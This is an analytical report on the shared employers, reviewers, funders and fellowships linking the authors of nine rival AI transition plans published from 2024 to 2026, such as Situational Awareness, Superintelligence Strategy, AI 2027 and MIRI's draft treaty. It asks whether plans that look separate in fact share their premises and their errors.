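# Shared employers, reviewers and co-authors among the writers of rival AI transition plans

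## The plans, their authors and what counts as a tie

A transition plan is a published account of how to get from present AI to superintelligence, or hold it off, without catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers on the subject expect first, means AI that performs at about the human level on the same tasks. Since early 2024, researchers, companies and a contractor to the US government have published many transition plans with conflicting advice. Some call for the United States to win a race, some call for a treaty to end it, and others propose something in between.

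The plans' authors come from a small field. Many of them have shared an employer, a funder or a reviewer, so there may be fewer separate opinions than plans. To study this, this report uses a fixed sample of nine plans published between February 2024 and September 2026.

### What the nine plans recommend

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known case for racing. Aschenbrenner extrapolates three trends. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make a tenfold yearly increase. The third trend is what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools so that it can work as an agent. He concludes that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that automated researchers would then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into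 a year or less. He expects the US government to run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, wants the laboratories secured against Chinese espionage, and holds that the free world has to keep its lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for that kind of lead would invite sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. A state that sees a rival nearing sole control of superintelligence can covertly disrupt the rival's training runs or, at the extreme, strike its datacentres. The prospect of this deters every state from seeking such control. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and to make chips at home. They think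 voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the military incentives.

The oldest plan in the sample is *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which the US State Department commissioned in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a firm of four people, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. *Defense in Depth* would bring AI under American law first and international law afterwards. The executive branch would start with interim safeguards and export controls. Congress would then create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, along with criminal and civil liability for AI accidents. An international agency to verify a global regime would come last. The plan's yardstick is the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current best, and its example regime aims at 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4. The cover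 carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so the State Department paid for the plan without adopting it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, wants a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) and puts runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth roughly half a million dollars, outside a monitored facility. The treaty also makes research that advances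 toward superintelligence illegal. The restrictions last until someone solves alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, which the drafters say may take decades. They concede that the treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will does not exist yet.

Two plans propose slowing down, a middle course between racing and halting. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, it recommends a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries scaling up cautiously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios that AI companies should be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up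 a trained system. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, describe the extra decade as time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

The other proposal comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and one of the companies in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his three steps: independent evaluators with continuing access to each frontier company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei starts with the kind of voluntary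 restraint in which Hendrycks and his co-authors have little faith.

The two remaining documents come from laboratories and cover only part of a transition. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) covers technical defences against misuse and misalignment, and omits most of what governments would have to agree on among themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) is narrower. It applies safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, to training. Neither document competes directly with a treaty, because a government could sign the MIRI draft and still ask for safety cases from whoever trains the smaller models that remain legal.

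*AI 2027* makes no recommendations. In *The AI 2027 Report*, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) offered a scenario as their "best guess" about the arrival of superhuman AI. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they deny mixing prediction with recommendation and hope that "what we depict does not come to pass". Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wrote down what it thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details it thought improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the story's AIs end up with. *AI 2027* belongs in the sample for its premises, which other plans share or dispute, but only the other eight plans can be compared on their recommendations.

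| Plan | Authors | Date | Publisher | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense in Depth* | Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris, Mark Beall | February 2024 | Gladstone AI, for the US State Department | License frontier AI under US law, then extend the regime by treaty |
| *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | The author | Secure the laboratories and keep the free world's lead to superintelligence |
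| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang | March 2025 | The authors | Deter bids for AI dominance by threat of sabotage; control chips |
| *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean | April 2025 | AI Futures Project | None: a forecast |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Rohin Shah and colleagues | April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Build technical defences against misuse and misalignment |
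| *An International Agreement* | Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett, Brian Abeyta | November 2025 | MIRI | Halt progress toward superintelligence by a verified treaty |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo | July 2026 | AI Futures Project | Delay superintelligence to 2040 by a US-China deal |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Dario Amodei | September 2026 | The author | Slow capability gains, starting with embedded evaluators |
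| *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* | OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI | Make safety cases for frontier training |

Excluding the two laboratory documents, the other seven plans have 23 names in their bylines, belonging to 19 people. The four repeated names are Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, who signed both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, going by the list of Plan A's authors in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

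*AI 2027* lists five authors, but according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, four of them produced the content and the fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote it in a livelier style.

Corporate authorship makes ties harder to count. Treating OpenAI's document as the company's work links it to everyone who ever worked there, without identifying who wrote it. Google DeepMind's paper has about thirty signatories, and the list doesn't show which of them decided what the paper would recommend. An author-by-author comparison will therefore find too few ties for the OpenAI document and perhaps too many for the DeepMind one.

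### Ties and lineages

A tie is a publicly documented professional link between two authors or two plans, such as a shared employer, training programme, funder, reviewer or paper. For example, David Abecassis, who later helped draft MIRI's proposed treaty, contributed ideas and early comments to the forecast *AI 2027* and wrote an alternative branch of its scenario, for which the AI Futures Project thanks him by name.

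A lineage is a set of plans that may share errors because their main premises come from the same people or institutions. Ties are on record, but a lineage has to be inferred from them, and one tie is rarely enough. For example, Abecassis may have offered ideas that the *AI 2027* team rejected. The inference is easy for the two AI Futures Project scenarios, because four people at the same small organisation signed both, fifteen months apart. Most pairs of plans fall between these two cases, so deciding whether they share a lineage takes judgement.

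Public agreement does not count as a tie. When Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman backed it and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too, Outlook India reported. This is evidence of the two men's opinions in September 2026, but it would be circular to use it as evidence that their companies' plans have common roots.

Only links that are both public and professional count as evidence. Friendships, shared houses and rumours do not count, even when they might explain more than a job does. For example, Aschenbrenner mentions in *Situational Awareness* that "my friends Dan and Collin" made a well-known AI benchmark called MMLU. Dan is Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*. This public sentence connects two rival plans, but it does not count because the link it records is a friendship. A joint paper or a shared former employer would count.

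A tie is a channel through which ideas could have passed. It doesn't show that one author took an idea from another, and it doesn't imply bad faith. In a small field, the people competent to criticise a draft are often the author's former colleagues, and a plan that no specialist had read before publication would probably be worse for it.

The records also have gaps. The AI Futures Project says hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027*, but its page names only those who agreed to appear. Aschenbrenner thanks nine people by name for formative discussions, and then "many others". So the lack of a documented tie between two authors is weak evidence that they never exchanged ideas.

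### Disagreement, separate origins and separate errors

*Situational Awareness* and the MIRI treaty give opposite advice but share basic premises, so opposite advice is not a reliable sign that two plans were thought out separately. Both start from the premise that superintelligence may come soon, through the automation of AI research. Aschenbrenner expects it by the end of the decade. Scher and colleagues write that timelines may be short, cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research, and think substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. Both also regard the control of such systems as an unsolved problem.

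Aschenbrenner believes alignment is solvable and that the free world's survival is at stake if authoritarian powers get ahead, so he wants America to lead. Scher and colleagues believe nobody is on course to solve alignment in time, in which case the winner of the race dies along with the loser, so they want everyone to stop. Because they disagree about alignment and China, their disagreement doesn't test the premise they share, that automated research will greatly speed up AI progress. If the speed-up turned out to be slight, his crash programme and their emergency treaty would both be much less urgent.

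Two plans are independent in origin when their main premises reached them by separate routes, whatever each plan recommends. Leaving an employer does not establish this kind of independence from it. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, one participant pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. The reply was that leaving proves he disagreed with OpenAI on at least one serious point, but not that most of his assumptions came from elsewhere. That is correct, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims independence, but it is not evidence that any particular assumption in *AI 2027* came from OpenAI.

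The Gladstone plan poses the same difficulty, although its three authors wrote as outside contractors and could appear to have no ties to the field. TIME reported that they spent more than a year talking to over 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some of what they learned about the danger must have come from inside the companies that other plans' authors worked for. The executive summary does not name the people interviewed, so these conversations cannot be counted as ties.

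Two plans make independent errors on a premise if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being wrong about how fast AI research will speed up. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If both plans took their estimate from the same source, that chance is 20%, and the second plan adds no evidence for the estimate.

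Plans with a common origin are more likely to share errors, but plans written by strangers can share them too. Harris and colleagues propose a licensing regime, Hendrycks and colleagues a theory of deterrence, and Scher and colleagues a ban. All three rely on the fact that advanced AI needs expensive specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain that governments can control. Each team could have reached that conclusion independently by looking at the chip industry. If training spread to ordinary hardware, all three plans would be weaker. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk to their own plan, and list hardware proliferation among the developments that could make verification impossible. Conversely, two colleagues who share every premise can still make unrelated arithmetic errors.

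When authors have worked together and read each other's drafts, their agreement is weaker evidence for a claim than agreement among strangers, because a single mistake can spread to the whole group. A reader who finds the same premise in nine plans therefore needs to know roughly how many separate inquiries led to it.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the institute's website, praises the forecast *AI 2027* for emphasising AI that improves AI, the forecast's central mechanism, and calls the ending in which companies keep racing the only realistic one. This endorsement carries less weight than a stranger's would, because Larsen, one of the forecast's writers, had earlier worked at MIRI, and Abecassis had contributed to it. It still carries some weight, since the same post dismisses the forecast's more hopeful ending as full of wildly optimistic miracles, which shows that its author was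 willing to disagree.

### How far the sample can be trusted

No register of transition plans exists, so the nine plans are a hand-picked sample. Each had to be a public document in English, from a named author or institution, that describes at least part of a path to superintelligence or a way to block it. The sample includes one text per author or organisation, except for the AI Futures Project, which published first a forecast and then a recommendation. Leaving either out would misstate its position. Including both deliberately adds one very strong link to the sample, which makes every average over pairs of plans a little higher.

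Taking one text per author also records each person's views at only one time. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) in January, setting out to begin "making a battle plan" against the risks of AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turns to principles for legislation, is dated November 2026. In the September essay, he writes that he became convinced only "over the last few months" that the pace itself has to slow. If the sample had used the January essay, the table might well list him as an advocate of building quickly but carefully.

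The sample also covers the range of proposals unevenly. Scher and colleagues sort existing proposals into five approaches: strict regulation and licensing, early support for defenders, a joint global AI project, racing ahead while slowing opponents, and preventing superintelligence until the world is ready. Gladstone's plan falls under regulation and licensing, Aschenbrenner's under racing ahead, and MIRI's own under prevention. No plan in the sample mainly recommends a joint global project or early support for defenders. None of the nine comes from a Chinese institution, although the MIRI treaty and Plan A both depend on China signing.

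The most serious weakness of the sample is that the plans were picked by hand, which affects the number of lineages found. People picking by hand tend to choose plans that the field already discusses, and well-connected authors get discussed more easily. The sample is most likely to miss plans by outsiders, whose errors would be the most useful to compare. It therefore probably overstates how closely connected the whole literature is, and nobody can say by how much without a list of the missed plans.

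## Where the authors have worked

Nineteen people signed the plans, excluding the two laboratory documents, and eight of them have worked for OpenAI or MIRI. Those eight wrote or co-wrote five plans, including the best-known case for racing and the draft treaty for a halt. The published dates prove that writers of rival plans were at either organisation together in only one case, that of Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo.

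### How to date a job

An employer's announcement is the best evidence of a move, but it can leave more than one date to choose from. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, dated his departure to 29 April 2024 but said he had helped run the organisation through July 2023. April 2024 is the right date for establishing who worked there, but July 2023 is probably better for establishing who set its direction.

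Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed the job a month later, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*.

Team pages are usually reliable about who works somewhere now, but they rarely give years. The AI Futures Project's current page lists MIRI among Thomas Larsen's former employers without dates. Organisations also overwrite old versions of these pages. Jonas Vollmer was the project's chief operating officer when *AI 2027* came out, but his name is no longer on the page, which suggests that he has left.

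Authors' own biographies can omit past employers. On his website, Aschenbrenner lists OpenAI and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where he researched economic growth. He doesn't mention the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, where he worked until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. Goldman (2025) mentions the job in a profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*.

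Press accounts fill such gaps but give inconsistent dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, and in "mid-2024" according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. April must be right, because Fortune (2024) reported on 15 May that he had left the month before.

A few months can decide whether two people overlapped at an employer. Overlap matters because people on the same team at the same time attend the same meetings, read the same internal drafts and can challenge each other's premises before either publishes. People who worked for the same employer in different years share at most what the organisation passed on, such as its documents, habits and taste in recruits. Colleagues in different departments fall somewhere between, depending on the organisation's size. The plan's publication date matters too, since a job an author took afterwards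 cannot have influenced it.

### OpenAI

Amodei, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner all worked at OpenAI, and between them they wrote or co-wrote four of the nine plans. Amodei left before the other two joined. In late 2020 he, his sister Daniela and other early employees left to found Anthropic, partly because they were concerned that OpenAI under Altman was becoming too focused on commercial products, according to Mathews and Goldman. Kokotajlo joined in 2022, as Time reported, and did scenario planning as a governance researcher.

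Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on the Superalignment team, which the company had just created to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. He and Kokotajlo were there together for at most 16 months, on different teams, and both left in April 2024. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, saying he had leaked internal information. He has said that he only shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real cause was a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk.

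Some evidence suggests that Aschenbrenner's premises were circulating at OpenAI when he worked there. A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed themes of *Situational Awareness* in a talk at a company-wide meeting. An expert on AI governance told her that he had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Both sources are anonymous, and the second was giving an opinion about where the ideas came from. If they are right, much of *Situational Awareness* repeats what the company's staff already believed, so it isn't a separate inquiry from other plans by people who worked there. Kokotajlo was on the staff when Aschenbrenner gave the talk, but no published account places him in the audience.

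Kokotajlo, however, had his method and at least part of his outlook before he joined OpenAI. He published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI, in 2021, and OpenAI hired him a year later. Before OpenAI, he had also worked at AI Impacts, a forecasting group, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a safety non-profit that Vollmer had co-founded. In the 2021 forecast he promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, which eventually became *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral source on its origins, but the 2021 post is public and dated. The post doesn't show where Kokotajlo got every later premise, and two years at a leading laboratory could well have changed his estimates.

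OpenAI's safety-case document of September 2026 has a weaker connection to all three men than the company's name suggests. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within weeks of Aschenbrenner's dismissal, after both of its leaders had resigned. Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Even if his estimate is somewhat too high, many of the people he and Aschenbrenner worked with had left two years before OpenAI published the document.

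Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has returned to the company. He worked there from 2017 to 2021, overlapping with Amodei for about three years. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its parent non-profit, as well as the non-profit's safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). A former colleague of Anthropic's chief executive now helps to oversee safety at its main rival, though he joined too late to have had much effect on a document that OpenAI published the same month.

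### MIRI and the AI Futures Project

The four people who drafted the proposed treaty all work at MIRI and give its Technical Governance Team as their affiliation. Peter Barnett worked for a time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment, and later moved to governance. Aaron Scher did independent alignment research before joining in July 2024. David Abecassis had been a video-game designer and led the design of *Teamfight Tactics*. MIRI's *Team* page lists Brian Abeyta as a researcher. Lisa Thiergart founded the governance team in February 2024, less than two years before the treaty came out.

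Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027* and the lead author of Plan A, did safety research at MIRI before he founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, in 2023. The dates of his MIRI job are missing, but if he left to start the group, he was gone before Scher arrived and before the governance team existed, and he overlapped with Barnett for some months at most. The job is good evidence that Larsen knew MIRI's arguments at first hand, but poor evidence that he worked them out with the people who later drafted the treaty.

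Thiergart joined MIRI in the summer of 2023 and helped found the team that would write the treaty, a plan for halting the frontier laboratories. She and Abecassis contributed ideas to *AI 2027* early on. The forecast was therefore connected to MIRI through this team as well as through a former employee. Thiergart later became a senior director at IST and then founded SL5, a project that designs datacentres meant to withstand attacks by states. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, SL5 works with the frontier laboratories and has drawn on more than 100 security specialists, some of them from the US intelligence community.

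Other former MIRI staff have gone to organizations that produced rival plans. Buck Shlegeris became chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Redwood also employs Ryan Greenblatt, the only one of Plan A's six authors whom the AI Futures Project doesn't list as staff. Evan Hubinger left MIRI to work on alignment at Anthropic, which builds the kind of system that MIRI wants to prohibit. Neither Shlegeris nor Hubinger signed any of the nine plans.

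The closest tie in the sample is among the four AI Futures Project colleagues who signed both of its scenarios. Brendan Halstead joined them for the second. Lifland worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and co-founded Sage, which builds tools that explain AI to the public. Dean and Halstead came in through fellowships. The group had different employers and quite separate careers before the project, so any premises they now share may have become common to them only after they met.

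### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Nobody signed any of the nine plans as an employee of Open Philanthropy, but the organization is relevant because two of its best-known thinkers on AI now work for Amodei. One of them, Karnofsky, spent part of 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy institute. At Anthropic he works on preparing for highly advanced AI and on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its more powerful models. He and Amodei already had a professional connection, since Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Mathews and Goldman also report that he is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with Dario. Private links don't count as ties in this report, so Karnofsky and Dario Amodei probably look less close here than they are.

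Joe Carlsmith followed him in late 2025. Carlsmith had joined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019 and later led its Worldview Investigations team, which set out to examine the beliefs behind the organisation's spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls a summary of the hypotheses the team was testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Ajeya Cotra wrote the team's report on when transformative AI might arrive, Tom Davidson wrote on how quickly it might then improve, and Carlsmith wrote on why it might seek power. Most of the nine plans rest on some version of these hypotheses. However, the reports were public, so an author could have absorbed their ideas without working at Open Philanthropy, and employment records would not show that influence.

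Carlsmith's new job is to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Neither his job nor Karnofsky's is to draft the chief executive's essays, and no published record shows that either man worked on *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei never overlapped at OpenAI, but one of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues at the FTX Future Fund now works at Anthropic. The fund's small team included William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and Avital Balwit, who is now Amodei's chief of staff, according to Goldman.

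### The national-security side

*Superintelligence Strategy* has three authors from three organisations, but Hendrycks also had formal roles at AI companies. He has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since 2023 and became an adviser to Scale AI in late 2024, both for a nominal salary of one dollar. The Center for AI Safety announced the strategy in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, along with MASK, a test of honesty in AI models that it had built with Scale AI. Hendrycks and Wang were therefore already working together through their organisations when they published the plan.

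Wang moved to Meta in June 2025, three months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, when Meta bought almost half of Scale AI and put him in charge of its work on superintelligence. One of his colleagues there was Nat Friedman, an early investor in Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. This gives the paper a business connection to *Situational Awareness*, but it came too late to have influenced either text. It may affect what Wang and Aschenbrenner write next.

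Schmidt's main link to government was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired. Congress created it in 2018, and it delivered its final report in 2021. Jason Matheny was also a commissioner. He did research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, and later directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He also founded a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and worked in the Biden White House. In 2022 he became head of RAND, a research organisation with long-standing ties to the US military.

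Matheny signed none of the nine plans, but he is included here because he shows how people and ideas from a small academic field reached the national-security establishment, which Schmidt came to from business. He doesn't count as a tie between two plans. If indirect links counted, nearly every author in the sample would be connected to every other, and the count would no longer distinguish close colleagues from people who have never met. Lifland's link to RAND would be a false tie. He ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which a careless researcher would mistake for a job at RAND.

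*Defense in Depth* has the weakest links to the other plans, since none of its authors appears to have shared an employer with anyone who wrote another one. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who ran a technology start-up before they founded Gladstone AI. Mark Beall worked on AI policy at the Defense Department and has since moved into political advocacy on AI safety.

### Plans against employers

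In the table, "overlapping" means an author of the plan worked for the employer at the same time as an author of another plan, and "non-overlapping" means they worked there in different years. The DeepMind row covers only employment at DeepMind, not the thirty or so signatories' earlier jobs.

| Plan | OpenAI | MIRI | AI Futures Project | Google, including DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense in Depth* | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
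| *Situational Awareness* | Overlapping | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not found | Not found | Not found | Overlapping |
| *AI 2027* | Overlapping | Shared, dates missing | Overlapping | Not found |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Not found | Not found | Not found | Overlapping |
| *An International Agreement* | Not found | Shared, dates missing | Not found | Not found |
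| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Overlapping | Shared, dates missing | Overlapping | Not found |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Non-overlapping | Not found | Not found | Overlapping |
| *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* | Shared, authors unnamed | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The seven plans with individual authors make 21 pairs. Excluding Google, eight pairs share an employer. The periods of employment overlap in three of them, don't overlap in three, and are undated in two. Six of the eight links depend on Kokotajlo or Larsen. The other two pairs are the AI Futures Project's two scenarios, which Lifland and Dean also wrote, and the plans by Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in different years. The network based on employment alone is therefore rather thin, with the AI Futures Project between OpenAI and MIRI.

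Nine of the 19 authors have no known employer in common with an author outside their own team: Wang, Alexander, Lifland, Dean, Halstead, Greenblatt and the three from Gladstone. For several of them, this may reflect youth more than independence. Dean was a student when *AI 2027* appeared, and Halstead is still completing his degree. People with short careers have had few chances to share an employer, and they may have learned most of what they know about AI from their present colleagues.

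### What a job cannot show

People who shared an employer may agree because they persuaded each other, or because the employer hired people who already agreed. Comparing what someone published before and after taking the job can help to separate the two explanations. This is possible for Kokotajlo, who published a forecast in 2021, and for Carlsmith, who set out many of his core views in public before joining an AI company. Carlsmith says he feels lucky to have done so, since people "are quite epistemically permeable" and a company can become an echo chamber. The comparison is harder for authors whose first substantial writing on AI came after they entered the field's institutions.

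Employment can also suppress the evidence that would settle the question. According to Alexander, OpenAI limited how far Kokotajlo could speculate in public while he worked there, and the sequel to his forecast appeared only after he left. Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Outsiders can read what staff are allowed to publish, but they can't hear the arguments in meetings, where most of the influence between colleagues would happen.

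The Google column treats a large company as a single environment, so an overlap there is weak evidence of a connection. Amodei was a researcher at Google in 2015 and 2016, when Schmidt was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, which had about 60,000 employees. The table counts them as overlapping, just as it does Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner at OpenAI. But a junior researcher and the chairman of a company that size may never have spoken, and the overlap explains almost nothing about why both later wrote about superintelligence. DeepMind's mark in the same column is no stronger as evidence, because it is based on Google's purchase of the laboratory in 2014, while Schmidt was chairman.

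People at the same AI company can hold different views. Carlsmith thinks he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, and he expects to disagree with his colleagues about how much it matters relative to other dangers. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked on the consequences of very powerful AI at OpenAI, in a part of the company small enough that they could plausibly have known each other's arguments. Their overlap deserves more weight than the one between Schmidt and Amodei, but less than the one among four people who wrote two scenarios together at the AI Futures Project.

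## Training programmes, fellowships and funders

On the *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project advises readers who want to get involved to consider a course in AI governance, the Horizon Fellowship, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, or MATS. MATS is a research fellowship whose mentors include members of the project who wrote the forecast.

Several of the plans' 19 individual authors were working on AI before these programmes existed, so their first views on AI can't have come from the programmes. More of the plans are connected by funding than by these programmes. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded the employers of people who signed three plans, each with a different recommendation.

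### How the programmes choose and teach people

MATS works like an apprenticeship. MATS says each cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, so a mentor typically takes one or two people. Fellows in the summer 2026 cohort did research for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. MATS offered each of them $15,000, plus $12,000 worth of computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. They could then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026 to train more people.

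MATS first reviewed all applications centrally for its summer 2026 cohort. Before that, each research stream reviewed its own applicants. Mentors who choose their own fellows can easily pick people who already share their views. Central review makes that harder, although a central panel may have its own preferences and would apply them to every applicant.

By the time it advertised the summer cohort, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years. It says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Its most detailed evidence on careers is a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni, so if the 80% figure comes from similar respondents, it is probably somewhat high. In a 2024 analysis, MATS listed three alumni who described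 their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains people for government instead of research. It places AI and biotechnology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). According to Opportunity Desk, the 2026 cohort trained remotely and part-time from January to March so that fellows could keep their jobs, then went through matching and placement by the summer.

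Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows in full-time posts since 2022 and was preparing another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. It claims a placement rate of 100%. Sources differ on how many fellows stay in policy or public service afterwards. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, says every fellow who finished has stayed, while Horizon's advertisement makes the safer claim that "a large majority" do.

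TechCongress, an older fellowship, sends technologists to Capitol Hill. It is in its eleventh year and has placed 140 people, and its founder says two-thirds of graduates move into public service or non-profits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon appears to keep more of its people in policy, perhaps because of its training or because its applicants already wanted policy careers.

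The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs shorter fellowships in which each person completes a research project and meets experts in the field. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) says that fellows chose their own projects. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) emphasises expert guidance. Both cohorts had supervisors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also takes AI policy fellows. The Atlas Fellowship described itself more broadly, as a global talent programme.

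### Which authors passed through them

Romeo Dean, the clearest case, was an AI policy fellow at IAPS, and Astral Codex Ten also describes him as a leader of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Jonas Vollmer co-founded the Atlas Fellowship before he became chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project. He gave feedback on *AI 2027* and helped run the tabletop exercises behind it, in which participants acted out the arrival of AGI. He could therefore have influenced its argument, though he did not write it.

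The dates rule out a past fellowship as an influence on some of the better-known authors. MATS and Horizon both started in about 2022. By then Amodei had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, Schmidt had finished chairing the government's AI commission, and Kokotajlo had published the forecast that led to *AI 2027*. Future plans will probably have authors with far more programme ties, since hundreds of people have now been through MATS alone.

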